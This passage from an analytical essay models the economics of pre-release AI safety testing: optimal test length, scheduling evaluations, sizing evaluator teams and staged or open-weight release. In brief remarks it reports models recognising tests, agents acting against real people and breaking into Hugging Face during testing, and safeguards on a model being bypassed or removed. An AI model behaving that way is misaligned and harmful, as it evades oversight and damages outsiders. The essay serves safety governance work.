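They also point out that findings have no value when a firm can repair everything at no cost, since it would do so anyway. A less extreme version matters for AI models. A developer can add some safeguards, such as a misuse classifier, without first checking whether the model has the defect. Suppose the $200 million fix is a safeguard of this kind and works perfectly. At p = 5%, the expected costs are:

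| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release without a test or safeguard | $250 million |
| Test for two weeks and add the safeguard only if the test finds the defect | $216 million |
| Add the safeguard without testing | $200 million |

The test passes the rule, but adding the safeguard straight away is better still, partly because the test would miss 40% of defects. With these figures, testing is the best choice only if p is between 3.8% and 4.2%. Below that range the developer should release the model as it is, and above it the developer should add the safeguard without testing. Skipping the test wouldn't work for a defect that the developer has to find before fixing, such as a particular harmful behaviour that calls for retraining.

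Developers can avoid many worthless tests by deciding beforehand what they will do with the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify, before building an evaluation, which decisions depend on it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluation reports list which results would trigger which actions, such as cancelling a release, adding a mitigation or redesigning the system.

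A test that can't affect the release may still help the developer plan its next model, or provide evidence in court if a state alleges insufficient testing. The developer can usually get these benefits without delaying the release, by running the test afterward.

### How long to keep testing

A clean result lowers the chance of a defect but doesn't remove it. If p, the chance before the test, was 5% and the test finds 60% of defects, the chance after a clean result is 0.02/0.97, or about 2.1%. That is below the 3.8% break-even point, so a second test of the same kind isn't worth running. If p was 10%, the chance after a clean result is 4.3%, and a second test is worth running if it is likely to catch what the first one missed.

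When testing is continuous, the developer has to choose a length. A common assumption is that a defect which is still hidden has the same chance of turning up in every week of testing. The chance of finding it within t weeks is then

d(t) = 1 − e^(−kt)

where k is the rate of discovery. With k = 0.5, testing finds 39% of defects in the first week and 39% of the remaining ones in each later week. The net gain from t weeks of testing is

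p·(L − F)·(1 − e^(−kt)) − C·t − K

The gain is largest when a little more testing would save exactly as much as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k·p·(L − F)·e^(−kt) = C

and therefore

t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p·(L − F)/C)

With p = 5% and L − F = $4.8 billion, testing saves k·p·(L − F) = $120 million a week at the start, when it is most productive. If C is above $120 million, no amount of testing saves more than it costs. The table shows the best length of testing for several lower values of C, including some of the estimates made earlier for a leading developer in 2025.

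| C per week | Best length of testing | Chance of finding the defect | Net gain with K = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 million | 7.7 weeks | 98% | $205 million |
| $16 million | 4.0 weeks | 87% | $134 million |
| $50 million | 1.75 weeks | 58% | $42 million |
| $100 million | 0.4 weeks | 17% | −$6 million |

Doubling the cost of delay, C, from $50 million to $100 million cuts the best test length by almost 80%. If the test also has a direct cost of $10 million, testing is worthwhile only when C is below about $87 million, so at $100 million even the shorter test isn't worth starting. A developer that overestimates its cost of delay by a factor of two could therefore skip a useful test.

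The same formula has been in the software literature since about 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe a model by Goel and Okumoto in which a program has an expected number of faults, a, and testers find each one at a rate b. Fixing a fault costs c₁ during testing and c₂ after release, and testing costs c₃ per unit of time. The best release time is (1/b)·ln(a·b·(c₂ − c₁)/c₃), if this falls within the software's life cycle. Replacing a with p, b with k, c₂ − c₁ with L − F and c₃ with C gives t*. c₃ can include any cost of late delivery, and if it is high enough the best choice is no testing, as it is here.

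The assumption that testing is most productive at the start is doubtful for AI models. Testers may need days to set up their tools and learn how a model behaves. Awasthi and Chaudhary also describe an S-shaped curve, which the software researcher Ohba observed, where discoveries start slowly and then speed up:

d(t) = 1 − (1 + φt)·e^(−φt)

With φ = 1, testers take two weeks on average to find a defect, the same as with k = 0.5. The best test length is now 2.5 weeks at C = $50 million and zero at C = $100 million. Above about $72 million, testing isn't worthwhile even if it has no direct cost. Any test worth running lasts at least 1.8 weeks. If AI testing follows this curve, giving testers a few days instead of a few weeks may waste those days.

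Testers can also adjust the length as they go. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a model by Dalal and Mallows in which the number of bugs is unknown at the start. The testers use the number found so far to estimate how many more they will find, and stop when the expected saving from further testing falls below its cost. Suppose they find ten bugs in two weeks with k = 0.5. By then they should have found about 63% of the total, which suggests there were about 16 bugs at the start. Another week would then be expected to turn up about 2.3 more. If catching a bug before release saves $20 million, the extra week is worth about $46 million, slightly less than the $50 million it costs, so they should stop. If they had found 15 bugs in the same two weeks, the extra week would be worth more than it costs.

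### Safeguards cost money after release too

A test takes up time once. A mitigation may also turn away legitimate customers for as long as the model is on sale, for instance when a misuse classifier refuses a security engineer's ordinary question. Write r for the share of the expected loss that the mitigation removes, h for the profit lost each week to refusals and running costs, and T for the number of weeks on sale. The mitigation is worth adding when

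r·p·L > C·t + K + h·T

Here t and K are the time and money needed to build the safeguard. As an illustration, suppose a classifier takes one week and $5 million to build and removes 80% of the expected loss. Its refusals cost the company 1% of a $100 million weekly gross profit for 18 weeks. The total cost is $73 million, made up of $50 million for the week's delay, $5 million for building the classifier and $18 million for refusals, so the classifier is worth building if p is above 1.8%. If refusals cost 5% of gross profit, the total roughly doubles to $145 million and the break-even p rises to 3.6%. Refusals cost more than the week's delay once they exceed about 2.8% of gross profit.

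If another week of work would cut the loss from 5% to 1%, doing it before release would cost $50 million in delay and save about $70 million over the rest of the model's tenure. Doing it after release would avoid the delay and cost only an extra $4 million for the week the cruder classifier is still running. Releasing with an over-cautious safeguard and refining it later is therefore much cheaper, as long as the refusals don't drive customers away for good.

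A developer can estimate r by testing the model before and after applying the mitigation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that neither result is enough alone. If the first test finds no dangerous abilities, the model may be safe to release even if it complies with dangerous requests, because its help would be of little use. If the first test finds dangerous abilities and the model still complies after the mitigation, the developer needs stronger safeguards before any release. The time spent on the second test counts toward t.

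### When nobody knows the probabilities

For ordinary product failures, a developer can base p and L on its own past releases, but the AI disasters that worry people most have no past cases to count. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts also can't list everything that might go wrong, and can't assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) similarly argues that the methods used for nuclear reactors and aircraft depend on engineers identifying in advance the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI system that anyone can use for almost anything doesn't meet that condition.

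Very large losses cause a separate problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. The rule would then justify any test that might prevent the catastrophe, whatever it cost, and no release with any remaining risk could be justified.

A huge but finite loss has a less dramatic effect. Raising L a thousandfold, from $5 billion to $5 trillion, lengthens the best test from 1.75 weeks to about 16, because each week of testing removes a constant share of the remaining risk. But this result depends on testing eventually finding every serious defect. If a fifth of them never show up because the model recognises the tests, an expected loss of $50 billion remains however long testing lasts. Delaying release further to run the same tests would not reduce that loss, so the developer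 would need another kind of protection or would have a reason not to release.

One reply to the objection is to estimate ranges instead of single numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) breaks a disaster scenario into steps, so that assessors can judge the likelihood and severity of each one and record their reasons. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently price them. Insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the US government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a specific street corner in Atlanta.

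These methods help with events that somebody has imagined, but the ranges they produce can be very wide. If a scenario has four steps, and the high estimate for each is three times the low one, the high estimate for the whole scenario is 81 times the low one. The estimates also depend largely on expert judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that relying on such judgement may be necessary for rare, severe harms, but says the limits of doing so for frontier AI remain underexplored.

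A wide range may still be enough for a decision, which is why break-even values are useful. Instead of estimating L, the developer can work out how large it would have to be for the two-week test to pay:

| Chance of a serious defect | Loss at which the test breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion |
| 5% | $3.9 billion |
| 1% | $18.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $184 billion |
| 0.01% | $1.8 trillion |

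If a defect could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's framework, a probability of roughly one in a thousand is enough to justify the test, provided the developer counts all the damage rather than just its own share. People who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 10% should then still agree to run the test. If their estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, they at least know that the probability is what they need to settle.

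In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model how long a developer should wait before releasing an AI model that helps both attackers and defenders of computer systems. They couldn't determine the cost of delay from public data, so they solved their mathematical model for a range of values.

The other reply is to set a fixed limit on risk without considering the cost of delay. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks outright instead of managing them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares only those pauses in AI development that keep risk below a ceiling and still meet a deadline. In its model, the benefit of a pause also depends on how much computing goes to safety work during the pause.

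Suppose a developer never releases a model with more than a 1% chance of a serious defect. Starting from p = 5% and k = 0.5, it needs 3.3 weeks of clean testing. If delay costs $50 million a week, that is about a week and a half longer than the optimum and leaves the developer about $24 million worse off on average, by its own estimates of p and L. At $120 million a week, the optimum falls to zero, but the limit still requires 3.3 weeks.

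The objection also applies to a limit on probability, because the developer still has to estimate p to know whether it has met the limit. OpenAI's thresholds avoid some of this difficulty because they depend on what a model can do, which testers can observe more directly than the chance of a disaster. The cost of delay can then help the developer choose the fastest or cheapest sufficient safeguards, but it doesn't determine whether the developer needs them.

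## Scheduling evaluations and sizing the evaluation team

A developer usually has more evaluations and mitigations worth doing than its staff can do at once, so some have to wait. The cost of this delay depends on the order in which the team does the work and on how much spare capacity it has.

### Dividing cost of delay by duration

A simple rule for ordering jobs is CD3, short for cost of delay divided by duration. For each job, the team divides the cost of a week's delay by the number of weeks the work will take, then starts with the job that scores highest.

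As an illustration, suppose a developer already sells a model and has one team for two jobs. A new feature would earn $6 million a week and take two weeks to build. A mitigation for a misuse problem would avert $12 million of expected losses a week and take three weeks. Dividing weekly value by weeks of work gives the feature a score of 3 and the mitigation a score of 4, so the mitigation should go first.

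| Order | Cost of waiting for the mitigation | Cost of waiting for the feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation first | 3 weeks, $36 million | 5 weeks, $30 million | $66 million |
| Feature first | 5 weeks, $60 million | 2 weeks, $12 million | $72 million |

The rule goes back to a proof that W. E. Smith published in 1956, about jobs waiting for a single machine. Write w for the cost of a week's delay to a job and p for the job's duration, and take two jobs, A and B, that are next to each other in the queue. Putting A first makes B wait an extra p_A weeks, which costs w_B·p_A. Putting B first costs w_A·p_B. So A should go first when

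w_A·p_B > w_B·p_A, or equivalently w_A/p_A > w_B/p_B

In the example, putting the feature first costs an extra 12 × 2 = $24 million, and putting the mitigation first costs an extra 6 × 3 = $18 million. The totals in the table differ by the same $6 million. If a longer queue breaks the rule anywhere, the team can save money by swapping at least one pair of adjacent tasks, so the cheapest order follows the rule throughout.

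The savings are largest when a long job of little value is holding up others. Emergn's *CD3* (2013), a consultancy's guide to the technique, gives an example with three software features. Delay costs $69 if they are built in order of arrival and $27 if they are built in CD3 order, mostly because a five-week job worth $1 a week no longer holds up the other two.

If the developer records the value of the mitigation as zero, its score is zero and it goes last. The developer's accounts will then show a waiting cost of $12 million, when the true cost is $72 million. With only two jobs, the mistake wastes $6 million. On a real list, new features with scores above zero keep arriving, so the mitigation may never reach the front, and each week without it costs another $12 million. A rough estimate is enough to prevent this. The mitigation stays first as long as the developer values it at more than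 $9 million a week, so an estimate 20% too low doesn't change the order.

Because the rule divides by duration, it also rewards splitting up a job. Suppose the first week of work on the mitigation produces a simple classifier that averts $8 million of the $12 million, and the work in the other two weeks averts the rest. The classifier scores 8, the feature 3 and the remaining work 2. Doing them in that order costs $46 million, $20 million less than doing the whole mitigation first.

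The duration in the formula should be the time a job occupies the scarce resource. If staff are the bottleneck and an evaluation takes them two days to set up and then runs on computers for ten, the team should divide by two days, because staff can start something else while the computers work. The team won't know exact durations in advance, but it can use expected ones. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks* reports that dividing by the expected duration gives a nearly optimal order even when several machines, or in this case evaluators, work in parallel.

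Complicated dependencies between jobs are a bigger problem, because the simple rule can then fail and no known method quickly finds the best order for every long list. An evaluation team with ten jobs can instead have a computer try all 3.6 million orders.

Emergn warns that CD3 is for scheduling work, not for deciding whether it is worth doing. A ten-minute test can have a high score because it is short, even if its result couldn't change the release decision.

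### How SAFe scores risk reduction

Reinertsen's name for the same rule is weighted shortest job first, or WSJF. Many large software companies know it from SAFe, the Scaled Agile Framework, which replaces dollars with relative scores. Scaled Agile's *Weighted Shortest Job First* gives the formula as

WSJF = (user and business value + time criticality + risk reduction or opportunity enablement) / job size

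A group of managers and engineers scores the jobs one column at a time. The group gives the smallest item in each column a 1 and scores the others relative to it, using the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20 and so on.

For safety work this has an obvious advantage over a forecast of sales. Risk reduction has a column of its own, and the lowest possible score is 1, so nobody can record a mitigation as worthless. The trouble is that the scores have no fixed relation to money. Here are invented scores for the feature and the mitigation, with a one-week bug fix added to the list:

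| Job | Value | Time criticality | Risk reduction | Size | WSJF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Feature | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

The feature now goes first, although the mitigation is worth twice as much per week. The group gave the feature 8 for value and the mitigation 8 for risk reduction, but the method doesn't make a point in one column worth the same as a point in another. The feature gets a 1 for risk reduction despite having no effect on risk, so the group can't calculate the mitigation's score as a ratio and has to guess. The mitigation would need a 20 for risk reduction to go first.

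Black Swan Farming's *SAFe & Cost of Delay*, an article from a consultancy that specialises in the method, objects to adding time criticality to the other scores. A job with no value at all would get a high score if it were urgent enough. The article recommends multiplying instead:

Cost of delay = (value + risk reduction or opportunity enablement) × time criticality

This is closer to the real definition, but with the scores in the table, the feature still gets 22.5 and the mitigation only 9. A mitigation for a model already on sale may be urgent even without a deadline, because the expected losses continue every week, but people tend to think of urgency as a deadline, such as a trade show or a rival's launch.

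A short scale also hides very large differences. Black Swan Farming's *Managing Queues in Product Development* reports that every list of work the consultancy has priced had a few jobs with a far higher cost of delay than the rest. Scaled Agile itself advises against relying on WSJF alone for the largest investments, where the gap between a 2 and a 5 could be worth tens of millions of euros. An AI developer's release decisions are at least that large, so it should estimate the cost of delay in dollars for any job that affects a release.

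### How a release gate changes an evaluation's priority

A release gate puts the evaluation of an unreleased model on the critical path unless some other task takes longer. Each week that an evaluation on the critical path waits costs C. *Maximizing Value-Added Time in PD* (2008) states the general principle that a queue on the critical path costs as much as the cost of delay of the items in it. Without the gate, the evaluation would often score badly on an ordinary list of jobs, because it earns nothing and by itself prevents no harm.

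Suppose the team has to choose which to do first: the $12 million mitigation or a two-week evaluation of a new model whose release is worth $50 million a week. If a gate makes the release wait for the evaluation, the evaluation scores 50/2 = 25 against the mitigation's 4 and goes first. Without a gate, its score depends on what someone thinks the information is worth. An estimate of $2 million a week gives it a score of 2/2 = 1, so it goes last, and the developer may release the model before anyone has tested it.

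This makes a gate useful even in a company where some managers care only about revenue. If someone enforces the gate, a manager who believes the model is perfectly safe still wants the evaluation to have enough staff. But the same manager would be equally happy with a shorter test, because a gate makes it urgent to finish the evaluation regardless of its quality.

When a release needs several evaluations from the same team, it has to wait for all of them, so the team should treat them as a single job. A two-week evaluation and a three-week evaluation become one five-week job with a score of 50/5 = 10. Giving each evaluation the full $50 million would count the same lost sales twice and push other work, such as the mitigation for the older model, too far down the list.

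The order of tests within the group matters if a failure sends the model back for retraining, because the team would then have to repeat the tests anyway. Suppose one test takes a week, another takes three weeks, and each has a 30% chance of failing the model. The team will pass the model or find a problem in 3.1 weeks on average if it runs the short test first, and in 3.7 weeks if it runs the long one first. At a delay cost of $50 million a week, the difference is worth $30 million. Reinertsen illustrates the same idea with a lottery in which players must choose a two-digit number at $1 a digit. A player who learns whether the first digit is right before paying for the second saves 90 cents on average, because the first digit is wrong nine times out of ten and there is then no point in buying the second.

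### Why a busy team is slow

Even in the best order, jobs wait if the team is too busy. The simplest mathematical model of this is the M/M/1 queue. Jobs arrive at random, they take random lengths of time (many are short and a few are very long), and one team handles them one at a time. If λ jobs arrive in an average week and the team has the capacity to do μ, the average time from a job's arrival to its completion is

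W = 1/(μ − λ)

If 0.9 jobs arrive a week and the team can complete one a week, the average job is finished 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 weeks after it arrives, although the work takes one week. The team is idle 10% of the time, but it can't save those hours for later, so when several jobs arrive together or one runs long, it needs months to catch up.

Increasing the team's capacity by 20%, to 1.2 jobs a week, cuts the average time from 10 weeks to 1/0.3 = 3.3 weeks. By Little's law, the number of jobs in the system is the arrival rate times the average time, so it falls from 0.9 × 10 = 9 to 0.9 × 3.3 = 3. If each job holds up work worth $5 million a week (an illustrative figure), six fewer jobs are worth $30 million a week. That is an upper limit, because some jobs won't be on the critical path and several may be holding up the same release.

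The next table shows how the average time for a one-week job depends on utilisation, the share of the team's capacity in use.

| Utilisation | Average time from arrival to completion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks |
| 70% | 3.3 weeks |
| 80% | 5 weeks |
| 90% | 10 weeks |
| 95% | 20 weeks |
| 98% | 50 weeks |

Harvard Business Review reported that the managers Reinertsen surveyed at the California Institute of Technology kept utilisation above 98% on average. The same article describes a drug company that judged its animal-testing department by how efficiently it used its resources. The department stayed busy, and the company's scientists waited three to four months for tests that took a little over a week. In the M/M/1 model, a delay that long corresponds to a utilisation of about 93%. The article recommends judging such a department by how quickly it returns results, and adding capacity wherever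 utilisation reaches 70%. Judging AI evaluators by speed alone would encourage them to run shorter tests, so a developer would also need to check what the tests cover.

The right amount of spare capacity depends on the cost of delay. If each job in the system costs h a week, and the capacity to do one job a week costs k, the cheapest capacity is

μ* = λ + √(λh/k)

Suppose k is $1 million a week, a generous allowance for staff and computing. With h at $5 million, the best capacity is about 3 jobs a week, and the team is busy only 30% of the time. With h at $50,000, which would be more typical of ordinary software, the best capacity is about 1.1 jobs a week, and the team is busy 81% of the time. So the 70% guideline may be too high for an AI developer. When there is no model to evaluate, the evaluators can build new tests or do research that they can drop when one arrives.

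The formula assumes that a larger team does every job faster, which is too optimistic because ten people can't always finish a test in a tenth of the time one person needs. A more cautious approach is to add a second team that works at the same speed and shares the queue. The average time then falls from 10 weeks to 1.25, though it can't fall below the one week that the work takes. The number of jobs in the system drops from 9 to about 1.1, so most of the benefit remains.

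### Variability, batches and earlier tests

Hiring isn't the only way to shorten a queue. The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that separates the causes of waiting:

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × τ

Here ρ is utilisation and τ is the average job duration. The variability terms are c_a, the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their average, and c_s, the same ratio for job durations. Both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue, so at 90% utilisation a one-week job waits nine weeks and takes ten in total. Halving both ratios would cut the wait to 2.25 weeks and the total to 3.25, slightly better than adding 20% to the team's capacity. Making only the arrivals regular would cut the total to 5.5 weeks.

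Krupka's manufacturing paper, *Time as a Primary System Metric*, lists common causes of variability on a factory floor, including equipment failures, work that has to be redone and unclear instructions. Evaluators have similar problems, and sometimes lose their capacity altogether. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents took action against real people during a test. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

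The effects of a stoppage can last much longer than the stoppage itself. If a team with a capacity of 1 job a week stops for six weeks while 0.9 jobs a week keep arriving, 5.4 jobs pile up. The team then has only 0.1 jobs a week of spare capacity, so clearing the backlog takes about a year. With a capacity of 1.2 jobs a week, it would take 18 weeks.

Large batches of work also cause queues. Krupka describes a factory that was about to buy a second machine for $1 million because of the long queue for the first. The queue formed because a worker moved parts to the machine in large loads to save himself trips, and changing his schedule made the purchase unnecessary. Harvard Business Review describes a maker of computer peripherals that tested its software in smaller batches and cut its testing time from 48 months to 2.5, though the article calls the results exceptional.

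An AI developer creates a large batch if it saves all its evaluations for the finished model. Testing more often costs more, because each round has its own setup and computing costs, but it catches faults before the developer has spent weeks training on top of them. Suppose a round of tests costs S, a new fault appears with probability q in each week of training, and every week that a fault goes unnoticed wastes X in training that the developer has to redo. If the rounds are T weeks apart, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 weeks on average, and the weekly cost is

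S/T + q·X·T/2

The best interval is T = √(2S/(q·X)). The benchmark set described earlier cost about $320,000 with eight repetitions. If q is 10% and X is $10 million, both illustrative, the best interval is about six days for a set that costs this much and roughly three weeks for a $5 million round of tests.

Earlier testing takes work off the critical path and can reveal dangers that a test just before release would come too late to prevent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation company, wants outside testers to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in this, since it is taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the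 incident supports its argument. According to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the middle of safety testing, before any public release.

Automation can shorten some tests much more than others. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers have cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 with little change in how models rank. For tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks, the best reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5. These savings may not help with a release gate, which depends on whether a model has reached a particular level of danger rather than on how it ranks against other models. A benchmark cut from 14,000 questions to 100 can give a good estimate of the average score and still miss a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

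A safer way to save time is to stop a test when more data would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduced a free tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This leaves more computing power for tests whose results are still uncertain.

### Peaks and fixed launch dates

Treating a development organisation as a queue is an established idea. *From Project to Process Management* modelled engineers as workstations and projects as jobs that move between them, and measured the share of time each project spent waiting. But an M/M/1 queue is a poor model of an AI developer's own evaluators, because the developer releases few models and plans those releases.

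Suppose a developer releases a model every 20 weeks, and each release needs ten one-week evaluations of the finished model. All ten jobs arrive on the same day and the release has to wait for the last of them, so with a single team it waits ten weeks. This is much longer than the average of two weeks per job that the M/M/1 table suggests for a team that is busy half the time, as this one is. A second team would cut the wait to five weeks and save $250 million at $50 million a week, even though both teams would be idle three-quarters of the time. A developer with a few large releases should therefore size its team for the busiest weeks and give little weight to average utilisation.

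A queue also takes a long time to reach the long-run averages of the M/M/1 model. After a year, a team that started with no backlog and runs at 90% utilisation will have, on average, between five and six jobs in its system, well below the long-run average of nine. By then an AI developer will probably have new models, new tests and a different team.

The model fits outside evaluators better because they serve several developers that don't coordinate their schedules, so their work arrives more nearly at random. It may even arrive in clusters if developers rush to respond to each other's launches. Demand is also growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators.

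The M/M/1 model also assumes that each job waits until the team has finished it properly. This assumption fails for both kinds of evaluator when the developer has fixed the launch date, because an overloaded team then runs a shorter test instead of delaying the release. The overload leads to missed defects, which don't show up in the release schedule.

The cut from weeks to days that some testers described to Axios in July 2026 suggests that this is happening. Meanwhile, the tests are becoming longer and more expensive. Models score so highly on routine cybersecurity benchmarks that Cisco had to develop its own to measure its new security models. Chris Canal, the head of EquiStamp, said he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments, which bid up the price, to buy unpublished vulnerabilities for a harder test. One AI company told him that its model could search the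 open internet for new vulnerabilities instead. That would save money, but it would let a model under test look for weaknesses in other people's systems.

Axios doesn't say how many testers reported less time, but published dates provide some support. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected them from developers' safety reports and evaluators' own accounts:

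| Model | Outside evaluator | Length of testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

These three cases don't prove a trend, because SecureBio and METR are different organisations and the models differ too. The GPT-5 schedule also left little time to act on bad results. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. If they had been bad, OpenAI would have had six days to fix the model without delaying the 7 August launch.

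The formula for test length gives a rough estimate of the cost of shorter testing. Suppose again that the chance of a defect is 5%, that catching it saves $4.8 billion, and that testing finds 39% of the remaining defects each week. If the defect exists, three weeks of testing would find it 78% of the time, and eight days would find it 44% of the time. The shorter test therefore raises the developer's expected loss by $82 million. If it also brought the release forward by 13 days, the developer would gain $93 million from earlier sales, slightly more than the loss. If the launch date is fixed and the test is short only because the evaluators were busy, no earlier sales offset the loss.

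In that situation, if twice as many evaluators found defects twice as fast, eight days of testing would catch 68% of them instead of 44%, and the expected loss would fall by $59 million. Two teams would probably find some of the same defects, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still pay for many evaluators.

Evaluators who are short of time may also have to limit how much computing each test uses, which can greatly lower the capability they measure. Researchers at AISI gave leading models 20 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each cybersecurity task. This raised the estimated length of task that the models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours of a skilled person's work to about 14. One simulated attack would take an expert around 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

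Outside evaluators have little leverage to ask for more time or computing power. Lawrence Chan told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them, and that this leads to short testing periods and limited connections. A developer could pay for more outside evaluators, and the figures above suggest that this would often be worth the money. But evaluators who depend on a developer for income as well as access may find it harder to recommend a delay.

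## Choosing between waiting, limited release and full release

A test can delay only part of a release. A developer can sell a model to a few hundred companies while testing continues, or offer it through its own website while withholding the files that would let anyone run a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier research that puts these choices on a scale, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through staged release and hosted access, to models that anyone can download. The developer gives up some control with each step towards openness. The developer's position on the scale affects both the cost of a delay and the size of the loss it can prevent.

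### What waiting is worth

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping the chance to learn more before making an irreversible decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that may turn out to be valuable. An owner who promises to preserve the forest forever gets benefits of 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it isn't. An owner who waits can still get 320 by preserving a valuable forest, but can get 140 by clearing a less valuable one. Clearing the forest at once would rule out the 320 for good. Waiting has value here because the owner is uncertain and can't undo the clearing, but only if the owner will learn more in the meantime.

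The two-week safety test in the worked example also has option value. But in the break-even calculation, a missed defect costs the developer the full $5 billion, as if the developer could do nothing about the model after release.

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release. Suppose the $5 billion loss would build up evenly over 18 weeks on sale, and the developer notices the defect after three weeks, when it has lost $833 million. The developer pays $200 million for the fix whether it finds the defect before or after release, so the test could have saved it only the $833 million. At p = 5%, the test saves an average of $25 million and costs $110 million. It is worth running only if the chance of a defect is above 22%, compared with 3.8% when the developer can't withdraw the model.

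Being able to withdraw a model helps less if the developer is slow to notice trouble. If noticing takes six weeks, the break-even chance falls to 11%. Withdrawal does not help against a disaster that happens all at once in the first week.

*Information and the concept of option value* shows that option value can't exceed the value of the information in the whole decision, but that some conclusions of this kind need modifying when a partial step is possible. Limited release is a partial step between waiting and full release.

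### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run, change and share the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. In the example, the loss could then continue well past 18 weeks, so a test could be worth running even if the chance of a defect was below 3.8%.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because an ability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in a downloadable one. It says developers should test what a skilled attacker could get from the model after removing its safeguards. It recommends full publication when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, staged or restricted access when the risk is tolerable only with protections,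 and no release when the risk is higher. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that itself publishes model weights.

Holding back weights can also cost a developer little, because it can sell hosted access in the meantime. If publishing the weights would add only $5 million a week to its profit, and the other figures from the worked example stay the same, the best length of testing is 6.4 weeks, compared with 1.75 weeks when a delay costs $50 million a week. Publication could reduce profit if other companies then host the model more cheaply.

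Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a short delay in releasing weights. The company launched the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, and that the weights came out on 28 August.

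Those two weeks may not have added much protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Tse and colleagues also accept that a little further training can often remove a published model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data more durable, but a developer can't do that in the last two weeks before publication. For a model with open weights, a late delay is therefore useful mainly for deciding whether to publish at all.

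### Patches and larger changes

Developers also choose how much to change at once. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that can make a cheap patch, such as a fine-tune or a bug fix, or an expensive "pivot", such as a new base model. The firm privately observes its technical condition and reputation, which drift at random. It patches when they fall to a lower threshold, pivots when they reach an upper one, and otherwise waits. It also controls how often it publishes news about performance and safety.

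Under these assumptions, the best policy sets one fixed threshold for each kind of change, with a short, announced silence around each. Debt doesn't affect the timing of patches if a new owner could easily redo them after a default. Debt can distort the timing of pivots, but it lowers the firm's total value by no more than the discounted cost to a new owner of redoing the hardest change. For example, if redoing that change would cost $200 million after a default in two years, the loss today is at most about $148 million at 15% interest, compounded continuously.

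In Buhai's model, reversibility is how easily a new owner can reset the technology, so a change can count as reversible even if the harm it causes is permanent. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, and Buhai proposes ways to test its predictions but doesn't estimate them from data.

The size of a technical change also doesn't reliably indicate its risk. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training, so in Buhai's terms it is closer to a patch than a pivot. Yet Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on one test of exploiting security flaws. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in training, tools or method of release.

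### The cost of delay during a limited release

Suppose the developer in the worked example first offers the model to selected customers and earns 40% of the usual $50 million a week, or $20 million. A week's delay to the general release then costs

C = $50 million × (1 − 0.4) = $30 million

The best length of testing rises from 1.75 weeks to

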